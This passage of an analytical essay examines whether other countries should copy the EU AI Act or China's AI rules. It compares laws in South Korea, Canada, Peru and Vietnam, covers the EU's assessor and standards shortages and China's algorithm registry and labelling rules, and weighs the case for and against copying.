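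South Korea's AI Basic Act, which parliament passed in December 2024 and which took effect in January 2026, is further from the EU AI Act. Both laws set stricter duties for riskier uses, and they share some transparency rules. But the Korean law has no equivalent of the EU's bans, and it combines regulation with tax breaks and research funding for Korean AI companies. Developers of "high-impact" systems file a risk review with the science ministry, and outside certification is optional.

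Many providers of high-risk systems can assess their own products under the EU Act too, so Bologa's contrast between Korea's approach and the EU's heavy inspections before launch overstates the difference. The penalties differ much more. The maximum Korean fine is 30 million won (about €21,000), while most breaches of the EU Act can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's annual turnover.

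South Korea has emulated the EU by Dolowitz and Marsh's definition, but in Rose's terms its law is closer to inspiration, so Koreans will learn little from the EU's results about how their own law will perform. Korean officials can order companies to fix faulty systems, but the fine for ignoring an order is very small for a large company.

Canada's government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in 2022, but the bill lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. Bologa considered it one of the foreign measures closest to the EU's approach. However, the EU Act was still only a proposal when the Canadian bill appeared, so the Canadian drafters could not draw lessons from how it worked in practice.

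Peru has passed two AI laws that resemble the EU's, but Bologa reports warnings that it lacks the oversight bodies to enforce them. If the warnings are right, Peru has borrowed the EU's rules without the staff and procedures needed to apply them. In the United States, Colorado adopted a law in 2024 that American lawyers describe as influenced by the EU, even as federal policy moved away from the EU's approach.

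Similar wording is weak evidence of borrowing. Vietnam designated official categories of high-risk AI systems in 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons, and the EU uses the same term. But regulators sorted activities by risk long before the AI Act, so the shared term alone doesn't show what Vietnam's drafters took from the EU. Evidence of transfer would have to come from drafting papers, advisers or passages that match the EU text.

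A broader comparison suggests that countries have adopted the topics that EU-style regulation covers faster than the duties it imposes. Schwab and colleagues examined rules relevant to general-purpose AI in twenty jurisdictions, including the EU but not the United States or China. Sixteen had provisions in at least three of four areas: risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. But only 22% of the provisions were in binding law, and no jurisdiction outside the EU legally required developers to evaluate their models. Schwab and colleagues trace the regulatory concept of "general-purpose AI" to the EU Act but did not measure how much each country had borrowed. Their findings fit Stone's observation that ideas spread between countries more easily than laws and working practices.

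### A global standard or one experiment among several

In *Digital Empires* (2023), written before the EU settled the Act's final text, Bradford described a competition between American, Chinese and European ways of regulating technology. Bradford suggested that AI "may well be the next frontier of the Brussels Effect" and was optimistic that democracies would come to prefer the EU's rights-based approach. Some democracies have taken ideas from it, but the case for a global standard looks weak at the end of 2026.

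Almada gives reasons to doubt that the Act will spread to foreign companies and laws. Many countries lack the technical and legal experts needed to apply the rules on high-risk systems and general-purpose models, so they may be unable to reproduce the Act even if they want to. The Act may also be no stricter than other countries' laws on fundamental rights, in which case complying with it would not satisfy those laws.

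The second is active resistance. In Bradford's theory, companies that already follow EU rules may lobby other governments to adopt them. Almada points out that the same companies may fight the rules if they find them too burdensome or can avoid them by selling different versions of their products. Brazil's experience with industry pressure supports this. Governments may also want their own law for reasons of digital sovereignty, or prefer to follow another ally.

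Crum also doubts the Brussels effect, and questions whether the EU should be seen as the rule-setter at all. Crum prefers Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin's theory of "experimentalist governance", in which independent governments face a common problem without knowing which solutions work. Each tries its own approach, watches what the others do and copies selectively. They may eventually agree on what works, but no central authority sets the standard. Crum places this and the Brussels effect on a spectrum, with the AI Act nearer the experimentalist end.

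Crum thinks other countries are unlikely to copy the whole Act, partly because its text leaves a great deal undecided. The Act tells companies to manage risks and document their choices, while standards bodies and codes of practice are to supply the details. It also splits supervision, with national authorities mainly responsible for high-risk applications and the EU's AI Office for general-purpose models. Crum expects the bans to spread more easily because they are more concrete, but South Korea did not adopt them.

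There is some evidence of influence in both directions. The EU took its definition of an AI system from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and its standards bodies work within international networks. But relations between regulators are less equal than in the theory when the US government threatens to retaliate against EU digital rules. Countries can also adopt different rules without learning from one another. A government that changed its AI rules after studying how another country's had worked would strongly support Crum. The EU's 2026 delay is not an example, because it followed political pressure and the absence of the EU's own standards.

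## Whether other countries should copy the EU AI Act or China's AI rules

Rose's method begins with a problem at home, and the EU and China wrote their rules for different problems. A government worried about software that unfairly rejects job applicants will find little help in China's generative AI measures. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) notes that they cover services offered to the public and leave out internal use. China is the better model for regulating deepfakes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* says China's rules cover AI output "more completely than any other regime", though they don't cover AI agents.

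A government that knows what problem it wants to solve must still choose between one broad (horizontal) law and several narrower (vertical) ones. O'Shaughnessy and Sheehan think the choice depends on how easily the legislature can act and how well regulators work together. A horizontal law gives businesses predictable rules and lets a government pool scarce expertise. But the legislature must be able to amend it as the technology changes, and the bodies that write the detailed requirements must resist industry pressure. Vertical laws can address a known harm without having to fit every use of AI. They work badly if ministries don't coordinate, because each ministry then builds its own tools. A sectoral regulator without money or technical staff also can't supervise companies effectively.

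O'Shaughnessy and Sheehan wrote in February 2023, before the EU had finished its Act. The EU has since amended the Act, about two years after adopting it. One of the changes in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moves AI in machinery out of the main high-risk regime and into the existing law on machine safety, which is a step towards the vertical approach. O'Shaughnessy and Sheehan also feared that industry would push the standards bodies into writing weak standards, but so far the bigger problem has been that the standards are late.

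### What the EU's high-risk rules depend on

The Act sets broad requirements and leaves the detail to technical standards, and a company that follows an official standard is presumed to comply. According to European Parliament Research, the only standard finished by October 2026 covers quality management, meaning how a provider organises its work. Without the others, a provider has to decide for itself what counts as accurate enough, and a regulator who disagrees has no agreed measure to apply.

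The rules also require outside assessors for some AI systems. According to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, this applies only to some biometric systems and to AI in products that already need outside assessment, such as many medical devices. Providers of hiring software, for example, check their own products. Even so, assessors are scarce. Taylor (2025), in *Euro Roundup*, reported that Team-NB, the association of bodies that assess medical devices in Europe, had warned that the shortage could "massively hinder" the Act. Team-NB later said that national authorities might not be able to start approving AI assessors until early 2027. Its members have an interest in an easier approval process, but the EU's amending law also cites the delay in setting up assessment as a reason for postponing the duties.

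A regulator must then inspect products on the market and order the removal of those that break the rules. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name a market regulator and a second authority to approve and monitor assessors. By 17 June 2026, nine of the 27 had named both and six had named neither, according to the Future of Life Institute. EU members are mostly rich countries with decades of practice in enforcing EU product law, so a country without that experience should expect to take longer.

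Finally, the Act relies on other laws, which a country does not get by copying the Act alone. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025) includes the maturity of a country's wider digital law among its eleven measures for classifying AI laws. In the EU, data protection law already limits what an employer may do with an applicant's personal data. The AI Act does not provide for damages, and the EU withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025, so an applicant who wants compensation depends on other laws and on the courts.

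### A hypothetical country without assessors

Suppose a country of 20 million people copies the Act's text. It has working courts, a small data protection authority and a medicines agency, but nobody qualified to assess AI. Many countries would be in a similar position.

Hiring software could go on sale there as the law intends, because the provider assesses itself. The weak point would be checking afterwards whether the provider's documents are true. The data protection authority or the labour inspectorate could do this if it had the staff.

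The copied law would cause more problems for AI that reads medical scans. It would require an outside assessment that nobody in the country could carry out, so without a substitute for that assessment, the government would have to keep useful products off the market or ignore its own law.

| Possible substitute | What it would do | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Accept EU certificates | Lets hospitals buy products that an EU assessor has passed | Local firms must apply in Europe, and the tests may not reflect local patients |
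| Give the job to the medicines agency | Adds AI checks to an approval process that already exists | The agency must hire people who can test software |
| Share an assessor with neighbouring countries | Spreads the cost of scarce experts | The governments must first agree on rules and funding |
| Let providers assess themselves, with spot checks | Needs the fewest staff | Inspectors may find a fault only after it has harmed someone |

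The medicines agency looks like the best of these for medical products, with EU certificates accepted for imports while it recruits staff. Singapore similarly extended its 2007 Health Products Act to require that medical devices containing AI be registered before use, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *How Leaders in the Global South Can Devise AI Regulation* (2025). The EU has its own stopgap, which lets bodies already approved under laws such as the one on medical devices assess AI in the products those laws cover, under certain conditions, for 18 months from 27 July 2026.

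But a government can't give the work to just any competent laboratory. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) examines how the requirements for assessors vary with the procedure they carry out. Assessors take years to train, like the master craftsmen missing from Britain's training scheme. With the substitutes in place, the country would be emulating the EU in Rose's sense, but otherwise the result would be what Dolowitz and Marsh call incomplete transfer.

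### What makes China's rules work

A company that has to file an algorithm in China completes a security self-assessment on the regulator's template. According to *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance*, the questions for recommendation systems focus on bias, manipulation and users' autonomy, while those for generative AI focus on national security, misinformation and harmful output. A national safety standard, which Georgetown University's CSET has translated into English, supports the filing and testing of generative services.

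By 28 February 2026, 796 generative AI services had completed the filing process, and another 481 applications or functions had gone through a simpler registration, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation. Local offices handle applications that use a model someone else has already filed. Products must display their filing or registration number where users can see it.

China's labelling rules require a visible mark and a hidden one in the file's metadata. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China* records that the mandatory technical standard took effect on 1 September 2025, the same day as the duty to label. Chinese providers therefore had detailed instructions from the first day, but the EU has not yet provided these for its high-risk rules.

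Companies have strong reasons to comply with China's rules. According to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), the regulator can take a service offline if it has not been filed, and app stores must check compliance before listing a product. Companion chatbots with a million registered users need a security assessment. The founder of one AI service, Alien Chat, faces criminal prosecution over pornographic content its AI generated. *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* names the Cyberspace Administration and the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, as the leading enforcers.

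These powers rest on national laws on data security, personal information and cybersecurity. An October 2025 update to the cybersecurity law added provisions on AI risk monitoring and assessment, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). O'Shaughnessy and Sheehan add that some of China's AI requirements are so vague that officials can use them to force almost any change on a company. A country with independent courts would probably find such rules hard to enforce, because companies could challenge them.

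### Borrowing the registry without the censorship

China's registry is the part of its system that other countries are most likely to want. Officials use it to learn what companies are building, what data they train on and what risks they have found. O'Shaughnessy and Sheehan call it a horizontal tool because regulators use the same registry under several vertical laws, so they don't each have to create their own.

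A government can keep a register of algorithms without controlling speech. The UK has an algorithm register, and the EU Act provides for a database of high-risk systems. But concern about speech shapes China's register throughout, including the test for who must file. A country copying it to promote fairness would need a different test, such as whether an algorithm is used in hiring or lending. It could keep much of the template for recommendation systems but would have to rewrite the one for generative AI. It would also have to decide whether companies must get the government's approval or only notify it. India's technology ministry issued an advisory telling companies to seek government approval before launching new AI tools, then dropped the requirement after industry objected, according to the Tony Blair Institute.

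A country can therefore borrow the registry, but it can't count on China's results. Chinese companies file because the regulator can shut them down, and a registry backed only by a modest fine might stay half empty. A later government could also add questions about content to a registry built for consumer protection, so the law should limit what officials may ask and let companies appeal to a court.

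### Is there a record to learn from?

Guides to the EU Act give different dates for the start of the high-risk duties, mainly because many predate the 2026 amendment. Taylor's article gives August 2026 and August 2027 as key dates. The amendment moved these to 2 December 2027, which applies to hiring software, and 2 August 2028.

Even then, evidence will build up slowly. A provider that lawfully put a system on the market before the relevant date can keep selling it without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Many of the hiring tools in use in 2028 may therefore be exempt. A government probably can't find out before 2029 or 2030 whether the rules protect job applicants.

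There is slightly more to study in the rules for general-purpose models, although enforcement began only a few months ago. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. This shows that the regulator is active, but it is too early to tell whether it has made any model safer.

China's rules have been in force for longer, but most of the available figures count what officials and companies did rather than the rules' effects. The 796 filings show that companies take the filing duty seriously. In April 2026, China Daily, a state newspaper, reported that regulators had summoned and warned the operators of three AI products, including the video editor CapCut, for breaking the labelling rules. Regulators were therefore enforcing the rules, but well-known products were still failing to comply seven months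 after the labelling duty began.

Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China's AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules* summarises an article by Yu Yonghe, a senior official at the Cyberspace Administration, who argues that labelling has turned questions about who made what into workable rules. But officials are rarely the best judges of their own programmes, and better evidence would show whether labels make people less likely to believe a deepfake, or whether fraud with synthetic voices has fallen. A foreign government can learn from China how to run a filing system, but it can't tell from these sources how much harm the system prevents.

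### The case for copying

If a country has the same rules as the EU, its companies can use one set of documents for both markets. This helps exporters, but copying the law does not earn a country easier access to the EU market. The GDPR is different, because the EU allows personal data to flow freely to countries whose privacy laws it judges adequate. One study found that these adequacy decisions increased digital trade by up to 14%. The AI Act has no equivalent, so an exporter from a country with an identical law still has to comply in the EU. An agreement under which the EU accepted assessments made in the exporter's country would probably help exporters more than copying the law.

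Countries that share definitions and risk categories can also compare incidents and pool their experts, even if their penalties differ. Copying saves drafting work, which matters to a ministry with two or three lawyers who understand AI. But drafting is a small part of the cost of a programme, and the EU has already revised the text. The EU originally obliged companies to ensure that their staff understood AI, but it now asks them only to take measures to support this, so a country that copied the 2024 version would now have a stricter rule than the EU.

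### The case against copying

Some European legal scholars object that the Act protects rights weakly because the EU built it as a product safety law. The EU can legislate only where its member states have given it the power, and the broadest power available was to regulate the single market. Product safety law treats risk as the likelihood of harm multiplied by its severity. That works better for a faulty brake than for a hiring tool that slightly disadvantages thousands of people without their knowing. The Act also leaves much of the detail to providers and private standards bodies, which have no special authority to decide what a right requires. On this view, a country that copies the Act will also copy this weakness, and people may wrongly assume that a compliant system respects their rights.

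Rose's advice to find out why a programme was created is useful here because most national parliaments don't share the EU's legal limits. If they copied the Act, they would be copying a compromise they never needed to make. They could keep the safety checks and add a right to challenge an automated decision in court. The Act's defenders can fairly reply that it was never meant to protect rights by itself, since it works alongside data protection and discrimination law, but this is much less reassuring in a country where those laws are weak.

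*How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South*, published in January 2026 by ITIF's Center for Data Innovation, makes a different criticism. It calls the spread of EU digital rules "regulatory imperialism" and urges poorer countries to write flexible rules with their neighbours instead. ITIF is a Washington think tank that tends to favour light regulation of technology.

ITIF's best evidence concerns the capacity of regulators. Kenya's data protection authority, which enforces a law modelled on the GDPR, reported a resource gap of 76%. Cape Verde's authority issued more than 1,300 authorisations for sending data abroad in 2022 but no fines. Businesses there were paying for the paperwork while citizens got little enforcement, and an AI law could easily have the same result.

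The economic evidence is less convincing because nearly all of it is about data rules. ITIF cites a finding that the GDPR led EU firms to store 26% less data than American ones, which is weak evidence about firms in Nairobi or about AI. ITIF also cites a 9.1% fall in South African output that a study attributed to restrictions on data flows between 2013 and 2018. The GDPR only began to apply in May 2018, so it can hardly explain that fall. The costs and benefits of the AI Act's high-risk duties are still forecasts.

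The Tony Blair Institute shares ITIF's doubts about copying but not its view of regulation. It says AI rules can't be "copied and pasted" between countries, partly because countries that mostly buy AI have different interests from those that make it. Many AI systems also handle local languages badly, so a product that passes its tests in Europe may fail elsewhere. The Institute advises governments in more than 45 countries, so it has some interest in telling them they need tailored laws, but the point about languages is sound.

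On innovation, the Institute argues that businesses need predictable rules and that people will avoid AI they don't trust. It supports this with research showing that countries with stronger contract enforcement attract more foreign investment. That research is a good argument for reliable courts, but it doesn't show that an AI law would have the same effect, so neither organisation has settled whether EU-style AI rules would help or hurt a developing economy.

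### What waiting would cost

The Tony Blair Institute also warns that inaction has consequences, because AI systems keep spreading while a government decides. Waiting until 2029 or 2030 would be a long delay for a technology that changes this fast, and it would harm people whom faulty systems turn down for jobs or loans in the meantime.

Copying early carries its own risk, because the EU may change the high-risk rules again before they apply. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the 2026 amendment was mostly cosmetic and left the Act's excessive demands on high-risk systems in place. If other critics keep up that pressure, a country that copied early could be enforcing duties that the EU has dropped.

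A government that delays an AI law can still act against harmful AI under the laws it has. In July 2024 Nigeria's consumer protection commission fined Meta $220 million for breaking data protection rules, and in September Kenyan courts allowed former Facebook moderators to sue under the country's labour laws over their treatment. Existing law won't cover everything, and it helps only where a regulator or court is strong enough to use it. But any government can start hiring and training inspectors now, and it will need them whichever rules it chooses.
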